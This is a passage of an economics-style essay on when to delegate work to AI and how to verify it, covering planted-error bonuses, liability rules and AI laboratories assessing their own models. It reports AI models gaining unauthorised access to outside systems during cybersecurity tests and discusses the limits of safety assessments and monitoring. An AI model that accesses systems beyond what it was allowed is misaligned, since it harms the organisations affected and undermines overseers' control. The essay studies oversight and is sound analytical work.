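The bonus is so expensive because the employer has to pay it for nearly every output, including those that were already right before anyone checked. When the error rate falls to a tenth of what it was, the bonus has to be ten times larger and the check prevents a tenth as many errors, so the stakes have to be a hundred times higher to justify the bonus. An owner who did the checking personally would find it worthwhile at stakes of $2,500, $25,000 and $250,000.

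According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a rational firm might respond by limiting or delaying its use of advanced AI, relying on the AI alone and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people alert.

A field experiment in Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* supports part of this account. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and gave some of the recruiters AI recommendations of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI made less accurate assessments than those with the worse one, who spent more time and effort on the résumés. Weak incentives could explain this, but so could misplaced trust in the AI. Pay may also do little to reduce people's tendency, seen in visual search experiments, to miss rare errors.

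The bonus would be unnecessary if employers could fine workers for missed errors. At an error rate of 1%, a fine of $25,000 per missed error would motivate workers to do the same check, and a careful worker would pay an average of $50 per task in fines. An employer could cover the fines and the effort of checking with about $250 per task in wages. But few employees could pay a $25,000 fine, and at an error rate of 0.1% the fine would have to be $250,000.

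More complicated bonuses don't fully solve the problem. Yin and colleagues prove that under any scheme that pays only for accuracy, the cost of motivating a given level of effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. For risk-neutral workers, though, the lower limit they prove for this cost grows only logarithmically. When the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, the simple bonus rises a hundredfold, while the lower limit only triples. The theorem leaves open whether a practical scheme could come close to that limit.

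Their remedy is to plant errors and pay workers for catching them. Suppose the employer plants an error in 5% of outputs and pays $5,000 for each one the worker corrects. If a worker who checks corrects 80% of the planted errors, each check earns the worker an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × $5,000 = $200, however reliable the AI is. The employer then pays an average of $200 per task in bonuses, the same as the cost of the check itself, and also bears the cost of planting the errors.

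Planting errors works only if people can't recognise them without checking the output. The AI's real past mistakes are the hardest to recognise as planted, but a very reliable AI makes few. Yin and colleagues tested their method on survey and protein data with simulated workers who responded to pay as the model assumes, so it is uncertain how well the method would motivate real people.

Employers can also reduce the cost by choosing AI systems whose failures are predictable. Suppose an AI errs on 1% of tasks, but all its errors fall within a tenth of the tasks, which workers can identify in advance. The error rate within that tenth is 10%, so a $2,500 bonus is enough, and the employer pays it only on those tasks. The average cost is about $250 per task instead of $25,000. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon describes knowing when to let the AI take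 a task as a skill of its own. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy in their study automated those cases and gave the uncertain ones to people.

### Making someone liable

Better pay can align workers' interests with their employer's, but the employer may still ignore harm to outsiders. According to MIT Sloan, the economist Christian Catalini recommends liability rules that make firms bear the rare, very large losses. Such rules also have to determine who pays when one company built the AI and another used it.

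*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) compares making the developer pay for harm with making the user pay. In its model, an expert such as a doctor or architect chooses between a safe option and a risky one that could harm a client. An AI advises on whether the risk is worth taking, but when it hallucinates, its advice is no better than a coin toss. The developer can invest in making hallucinations rarer, although users can't observe that investment. The expert can pay to double-check the advice. In a 2025 version of the paper, the double-check catches only some hallucinations and never raises a false alarm.

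Suppose an architect would earn $10,000 more from an innovative design than from a proven one. The innovative design has a 30% chance of failing. If it failed, it would cost the client $100,000 and the architect $5,000 in lost reputation. An AI that hallucinates 20% of the time has advised that the design is sound, and there is a 15% chance that this advice is a hallucination. If it is, going ahead would lose the architect and client a combined $21,500 on average. A double-check that catches 80% of hallucinations is therefore worth about $2,600 to the two of them together.

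If the architect is liable, that check is clearly worth $1,000. If the developer is liable, the architect risks only the $5,000 loss of reputation and would go ahead even after finding a hallucination. The check is then worthless to the architect, although it would save the client money.

User liability gives the expert the right incentives to check and to choose between the options, but it gives the developer no reason to invest in accuracy that customers can't observe. De Chiara and colleagues find that user liability is better overall only when it leads to checking that matters. If AI becomes accurate enough to make checking unnecessary, the developer should be liable instead.

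Some of their other results are less intuitive. Developer liability can make experts use AI less, because they foresee that they won't bother to check its work and that a failure would still damage their reputation. Better underlying technology can lead people to stop checking while checking is still worthwhile. If people become better at checking, the developer may let accuracy fall too far.

One compromise is to make the developer liable unless the user failed to check. De Chiara and colleagues find that this option leaves even fewer cases for making only the user liable, mainly where the expert's reputation matters little. But a court would need evidence to tell whether the user checked, and a quick glance may leave the same records as a careful review.

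The law is still unsettled. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies strict liability to AI products, so victims don't have to prove that the producer was at fault. A separate AI Liability Directive would have created a presumption that AI operators were at fault for a broad range of damage, but the EU published its withdrawal in October 2025 (cited in *Insuring the Fallback*, 2026). Some developers accept liability voluntarily. Microsoft has promised to protect paying customers from copyright claims over its AI's output. De Chiara and colleagues interpret this promise as a way for the company to commit itself to avoiding infringement.

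Liability works only up to the amount the liable party can pay. Hay and Spier (2005), cited by De Chiara and colleagues, found that when a product's users can't cover the harm they cause, it may be best to make the manufacturer pay the rest. That doesn't help when the manufacturer can't cover the rest either.

### A laboratory that assesses its own model

Suppose an AI laboratory has to assess whether its next model is safe to release. Delegating the assessment to its current model would bring the release forward by several weeks, which is worth $200 million to the laboratory. It would also add a one-in-a-thousand chance of missing a flaw that leads to a catastrophe. The expected harm would therefore exceed the laboratory's gain if the catastrophe did more than $200 billion of harm.

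If the catastrophe would cost the world $1 trillion, delegating adds $1 billion of expected harm, and the laboratory should keep the work with people. But if the laboratory can lose at most $50 billion, its own expected loss is $50 million, and delegating looks to the laboratory like a gain of $150 million. This holds even if its managers know all the error rates exactly and use the corrected rule.

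The benefit of saving time also depends on whose gains and losses are counted. If $150 million of the $200 million comes from winning customers before a rival does, that part is the rival's loss. The benefit to everyone is then $50 million, and the break-even harm falls to $50 billion. But if an earlier release also gave the public $900 million in benefits that the laboratory couldn't charge for, delegating would be worthwhile overall, and a laboratory that had to pay for all the harm would be too cautious.

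A laboratory that uses its own AI is both developer and user, so liability does not have to be divided between them. Delegating would still look profitable to the laboratory unless it had to bear a fifth of the harm, or $200 billion. That is four times what it could lose, so no penalty imposed afterward would be enough to deter it. Its managers and staff may care about the harm for its own sake, which would narrow the gap, but competition makes that harder to rely on.

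A government could instead require an outside reviewer to approve the assessment before release. This doesn't depend on the laboratory's ability to pay afterwards, but the reviewer also needs a reason to look hard. Paying for correct verdicts would work badly, because serious flaws may be rare and a missed one might not come to light for years. The reviewer's client could plant flaws in some of the models it sends for review and pay for each one found, as Yin and colleagues suggest for ordinary work. That would reward a thorough search, but only for the kinds of flaw that somebody thought to plant.

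## Applying the rule to AI safety work

AI safety work includes ordinary security engineering as well as advice, prediction and judgement about systems that nobody fully understands. Four tasks cover most of that range: a patch for a security hole, a policy memo for a government, a forecast used in planning, and a safety assessment that determines whether a model is released.

### A patch, a memo and a forecast

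A security patch can leave the hole open or break something that used to work. The reviewer can test for both by repeating the original attack and running the existing tests. Breakage usually shows up within hours, and the team can go back to the previous version. An incomplete fix may go unnoticed until an attacker finds it, and rolling back the patch does not recover stolen data. Checking a patch can take nearly as much work as writing it, because the reviewer may have to understand a thousand lines of surrounding code to judge a ten-line change.

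In 2026 Anthropic delegated a different security task, a search for incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. A misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), an AI-run search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth, from January. Staff came across that set in August while collecting transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

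If there were only four incidents, the search had a recall of 75%. Reading the 141,000 transcripts more carefully would not have raised the recall, because the fourth incident wasn't among them. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The company told everyone affected, but it could not undo the access.

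A policy memo can misstate a fact, misread a law or recommend something that doesn't follow from the evidence. Checking the sources catches many factual errors, but a recommendation can't be tested the way an attack can, by repeating it. People may not notice a bad recommendation until years later, when the policy has worse results than expected, and even then they may blame something else. The writer can easily correct the memo until officials act on it, but after that the government may have to amend a law to undo the mistake.

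One such document was Anthropic's letter to the US Congress about its models' unauthorised access. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts a critic's complaint that the letter blamed the misconfiguration and played down the possibility of misaligned goals. Anthropic later had to walk the letter back, and its chief executive agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. The critic objected to the letter's interpretation of events, which a fact-checker could easily have approved.

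Errors in a forecast are harder to detect. If a planner receives a forecast of 10% for an event when the evidence supports 30%, the event still fails to happen 70% of the time, and the forecast looks fine. Even twenty such forecasts might not expose the mistake. If the events are independent and each has a 30% chance, there is a 24% chance that four or fewer happen, and that result would be unremarkable if 10% were right. A reviewer can check the data and reasoning behind a forecast, but the outcome of a long-range forecast may not be known until the planner has spent the money. How much the planner can then undo depends on the plan. For example, leasing computers for a year is easier to reverse than building a data centre.

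### What happened when agents did open-ended research

The best evidence on delegating work like the memo comes from research tasks. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing time for experiments. The papers' authors graded the results as they would a submission to a leading conference, giving one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale of one to six.

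The agents did all the engineering, including fixing crashed machines and running hundreds of experiments, but their judgement was much worse. They began with reasonable hypotheses, dropped them after small, weak tests, and presented the negative results as findings. In one paper, they tried a few times to find a useful signal inside a model, failed, and claimed that no such signal existed. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented their results, so these look like honest mistakes.

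The authors had spent months on their own papers and needed only days to grade the agents' versions. That ratio of checking time to production time is very low, but they could grade so quickly and well because they had already worked on the same question for months. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that an ordinary reviewer with a few hours could establish whether an AI's finding was correct, new and useful. Similarly, a ministry that has already studied a question in depth can check an AI's memo about it, but no longer needs the memo much.

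The agents also got about fifteen rounds of review from an AI that saw only the finished paper. It never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the problems that the human experts raised later. But both papers deserved rejection, so the reviewer's false-alarm rate is unknown, and it might have rejected good papers too.

Two failures in two attempts show, with 95% confidence, only that agents like these fail more than about 22% of the time. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways, but stronger models have come out since. The experts spotted the failures at once, so the failures were more wasteful than dangerous. The harm comes from a flawed memo that is plausible enough for a less expert reader to accept.

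### A safety assessment and its reviewers

A safety assessment can reach the wrong conclusion, or the right conclusion by a bad argument. A wrong conclusion may lead a laboratory to deploy a dangerous model. A bad argument for a correct conclusion does no harm at first, but the laboratory may reuse it to assess a more capable model.

These assessments take a lot of work to produce. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes one by Anthropic that took six months, required information from hundreds of people and ran to 60 pages. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is about three times as long. It considers reversible and irreversible threats separately and includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. That review can't replace an outside one, because Claude might share a blind spot with the models under assessment.

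In METR's outside review in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The second concern is about recall. If a method would give a low-risk result whether or not a model was misaligned, that result is not evidence of safety.

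The review was a light check. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so the review did not cover evidence left out of that version. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted the text but did neither. It has since announced much greater access for outside evaluators.

The review appeared 97 days after 15 July, the last date the report covers, which limited what it could achieve. A review that comes out after people have started using a model can't stop an error from reaching use, so it doesn't improve recall. It can only help people discover the error sooner. In November, nearly four months after 15 July, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

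People also make mistakes in such assessments. METR (2026) reviewed the previous report, from February, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR accepted the report's conclusion partly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the August report also disclosed that some filters against chemical and biological weapons had been off for eleven months without anyone noticing, which led Anthropic to revise a rating retroactively. This affected 133 million contractor chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Nobody has measured h for safety assessments, but it is probably well above zero.

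### How the ranking reverses

The next table uses invented numbers to show how the rule works. For both tasks, the AI errs 15% of the time, a person errs 5% of the time, the checker wrongly rejects 5% of sound outputs, and the AI itself costs nothing.

| | Security patch | Policy memo |
|---|---|---|
| Production cost (P) | $2,000 | $10,000 |
| Verification cost (V) | $1,200 | $1,000 |
| Ratio (V/P) | 0.6 | 0.1 |
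| Recall (r) | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Harm per error (H) | $5,000 | $500,000 |
| Residual error rate (q) | 2.4% | 10.9% |
| Highest ratio at which delegating is worthwhile | 0.89 | −2.06 |
| Expected cost by hand | $2,250 | $35,000 |
| Expected cost, delegated and checked | $1,674 | $56,563 |
| Expected cost, delegated unchecked | $750 | $75,000 |

Under the corrected rule, the patch is the better task to delegate, even though the memo looks much better by the ratio. Delegating the patch with a check saves about $576, while delegating the memo with a check adds about $21,600 to its expected cost. The memo's threshold is negative, so delegating it would be the worse choice even if the check were free.

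Checking the AI's patch isn't worthwhile at these stakes, because the $1,200 check costs more than the harm it prevents. It becomes worthwhile when an error costs more than about $12,300, as it might in a hospital's records system. Writing the patch by hand is never the cheapest option, because checked AI patches contain fewer errors than patches the person writes.

With these error rates, delegation is the worse choice only when a weak check and high stakes occur together, as they do for the memo. Swapping inputs between the two tasks shows this. If the memo had the patch's recall of 0.9, delegating it would cost about $14,700, less than half the cost of writing it by hand. If it had the patch's harm of $5,000, delegating it would cost about $2,400, compared with $10,250 by hand. Delegation would still be better for the patch with either the memo's recall or the memo's harm, but with both,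 it would cost about $56,100, compared with $27,000 by hand.

The next table changes one of the memo's inputs at a time.

| Input | Assumed value | Delegating the memo becomes better if it is |
|---|---|---|
| AI error rate (e) | 15% | Below 9.0% |
| Human error rate (h) | 5% | Above 9.7% |
| Recall (r) | 0.3 | Above 0.61 |
| Harm (H) | $500,000 | Below $137,000 |
| Production cost (P) | $10,000 | Above $34,000 |
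| Verification cost (V) | $1,000 | No value is low enough |
| False-alarm rate (f) | 5% | No value is low enough |

Of the two numbers in the ratio, V can't change the decision about the memo, and P can only if it more than triples. A modest change in either error rate would be enough to change it, and a better model might well bring e below 9%. The decision therefore needs revisiting whenever the AI improves.

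The same calculation gives a rough answer for the safety assessment. With the memo's ratio, recall and error rates, break-even harm is about 13.7 times the production cost, or about $68 million for an assessment that costs $5 million to produce. Most errors in an assessment would not lead to a catastrophe, so H is the cost of a catastrophe multiplied by the chance that a missed error causes one. For a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion, people should do the assessment themselves if that chance is above about one in 15,000. If people got 10% of assessments wrong instead of 5%, the threshold would be about one in 3,400.

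A laboratory would struggle to show that the chance is so low. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is hard to set a confident upper limit on the risk of losing control of AI, even over a few months. A cap on the probability of catastrophe may suit this task better than an average, but it would need the same missing evidence.

### The objection that the inputs are guesses

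Someone could fairly object that a formula full of guesses only looks rigorous. Nobody knows the recall of a ministry's reviewers to within ten percentage points, and a manager who wants to delegate can choose numbers that justify it. The crude ratio at least uses two quantities people can observe.

Kirgis and colleagues provide some support for this objection. Before the experiment, they asked twelve coauthors who work on AI research, evaluation and policy to predict how the agents would do. The predictions varied widely. The median prediction was a 30% chance of at least a "weak accept", which is reasonable given two rejections. But nine of the eleven who answered a question about technical failures expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, whereas the agents resolved all but one of the obstacles they met. If specialists can be so wrong about how an AI will fail, we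 should put little trust in a manager's estimate of e.

But leaving out a quantity also means guessing its value. Anyone who delegates the memo because its ratio is 0.1 treats the added harm, (q − h)H, as negligible. In the example, it is almost $30,000, three times the cost of writing the memo.

Break-even analysis also doesn't require a precise estimate of the harm. Officials only need to decide whether a bad memo would cost more or less than $137,000. They may not know whether it would cost $500,000 or $5 million, but both are above that figure. If the harm is close to $137,000, the two options cost about the same on average, so choosing the wrong one loses little.

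The $137,000 figure also depends on guesses. If the AI's error rate could be anywhere from 10% to 20%, and recall anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4, break-even harm ranges from about $72,000 to $572,000. A $20,000 error is below that range and a $5 million error is above it. The assumed $500,000 is inside it, near the top, so the case against delegating the memo is good but not certain. The officials could settle the question by measuring recall with planted errors, but refining V would not be worth the effort.

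Manipulation is harder to prevent. One safeguard is to have someone who gains nothing from the delegation write down an estimate of H before anyone calculates the break-even figure. A manager who wants a different answer then has to argue openly with that person.

### Rules without arithmetic

Another way to handle uncertain inputs is to sort tasks by traits that Tomašev and colleagues list, such as criticality, verifiability and reversibility. They would allow delegation with little trust when a task's result is easy to verify, and require tighter limits on authority when its effects are irreversible. The four safety tasks might be rated as follows.

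| Task | Criticality | Verifiability | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security patch | Medium | High | High, unless an attacker gets in first |
| Policy memo | High | Low | High until officials act, then low |
| Forecast | Depends on the plan | Low for a single forecast | Depends on the plan |
| Safety assessment | Very high | Low | Uncertain after release |

Unlike the ratio, these ratings put the patch and the memo in the right order. They are also quick to assign, and readers are unlikely to mistake "high" for a measurement. A calculation adds little when all three traits favour the same decision.

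The ratings are less useful when the traits conflict, because they don't show how much verifiability would make up for, say, a tenfold increase in criticality. Verifiability also combines V and r in one trait, although the memo is easy to check badly and hard to check well. The three traits also leave out who does the task. Suppose a ministry has two kinds of memo with identical ratings and the costs in the example. The AI gets 15% of the first kind wrong and 7.5% of the second. The ministry should write the first kind itself but delegate the second unless an error costs more than $1.4 million.

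Tomašev and colleagues also want the delegator to obtain estimates of success rate, cost and duration, and to skip the whole procedure for short, routine tasks where its overhead would exceed the task's value. Both steps require calculation, so these traits work best as a first sort to find the tasks that need it.

### Between delegating and refusing

The memo calculation is for the whole memo, but the ministry could delegate part of it. Tomašev and colleagues recommend dividing any task that is too subjective, costly or complex to verify until each part can be verified with the available checks.

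Suppose gathering the memo's evidence costs $6,000 and writing the recommendation costs $4,000. The AI gets the evidence wrong in 5% of memos, and a person does in 2%. Checking every source costs $1,800 and catches 90% of the AI's errors. A person still writes the recommendation and gets it wrong 3% of the time. Dividing the memo this way has an expected cost of about $24,800, compared with $35,000 for doing it all by hand and $56,600 for delegating it all. About a third of the $10,200 saved over doing it by hand comes from reduced work, and the rest comes from the source check preventing harm from factual errors.

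Dividing a task can also create errors. If the AI leaves out an important study, the person will write the recommendation without that evidence, even if every source the AI cites is accurate. In this example, dividing the memo stops being worthwhile if such omissions spoil more than about 2% of memos.

Even when AI writes only the first draft, a small rise in the person's error rate can cancel the saving. Suppose rewriting an AI draft saves 30% of the person's time, or $3,000 on the memo. At $500,000 per error, the saving disappears if starting from the AI's draft raises the person's error rate by 0.6 percentage points, from 5% to 5.6%. A persuasive draft with a mistaken premise could easily do that. For the patch, where the draft saves $600 and an error costs $5,000, the error rate could rise by 12 points before the saving disappeared.

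It may be safer to have the person write the memo and the AI criticise it. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers gave the agents useful criticism but mixed serious problems with minor ones, and the agents treated them as equally important. A person would have to sort through the comments. If sorting took $500 of time and exposed 30% of the person's errors, it would prevent $7,500 of expected harm per memo, not counting the cost of corrections.

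A better check, with a recall of 0.9, would make delegating the memo worthwhile even if the check cost up to about $21,300, more than twice the cost of writing the memo. But the ministry could use the same check on memos written by people. If it checked both, the AI's memo would be only about $2,000 cheaper. Most of the gain comes from the check, so the ministry should consider buying it whoever writes the memo.

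Safety assessments may need better evidence before anyone can check them well. Cotra argues that companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, so outside investigators should first help produce concrete evidence about the risks. Publishing that evidence would let other scientists judge the evaluators too, but companies have commercial reasons to withhold it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive access, which let them check its claims. It then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Readers therefore have limited means of checking METR's own claims.

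A laboratory could still delegate much of the work in an assessment, such as searching transcripts, running tests and drafting descriptions of the results. People would decide which transcripts to search and which threats to consider, because the incident Anthropic missed was in a set of transcripts that the search never covered. They would also make the final judgement. An outside review could stop a mistaken approval only if it finished before the model went into use, including use inside the laboratory. METR (2026) considers periodic assessments of a whole company more promising than assessing each model at its public release, when the laboratory's staff may already have been using it for months.
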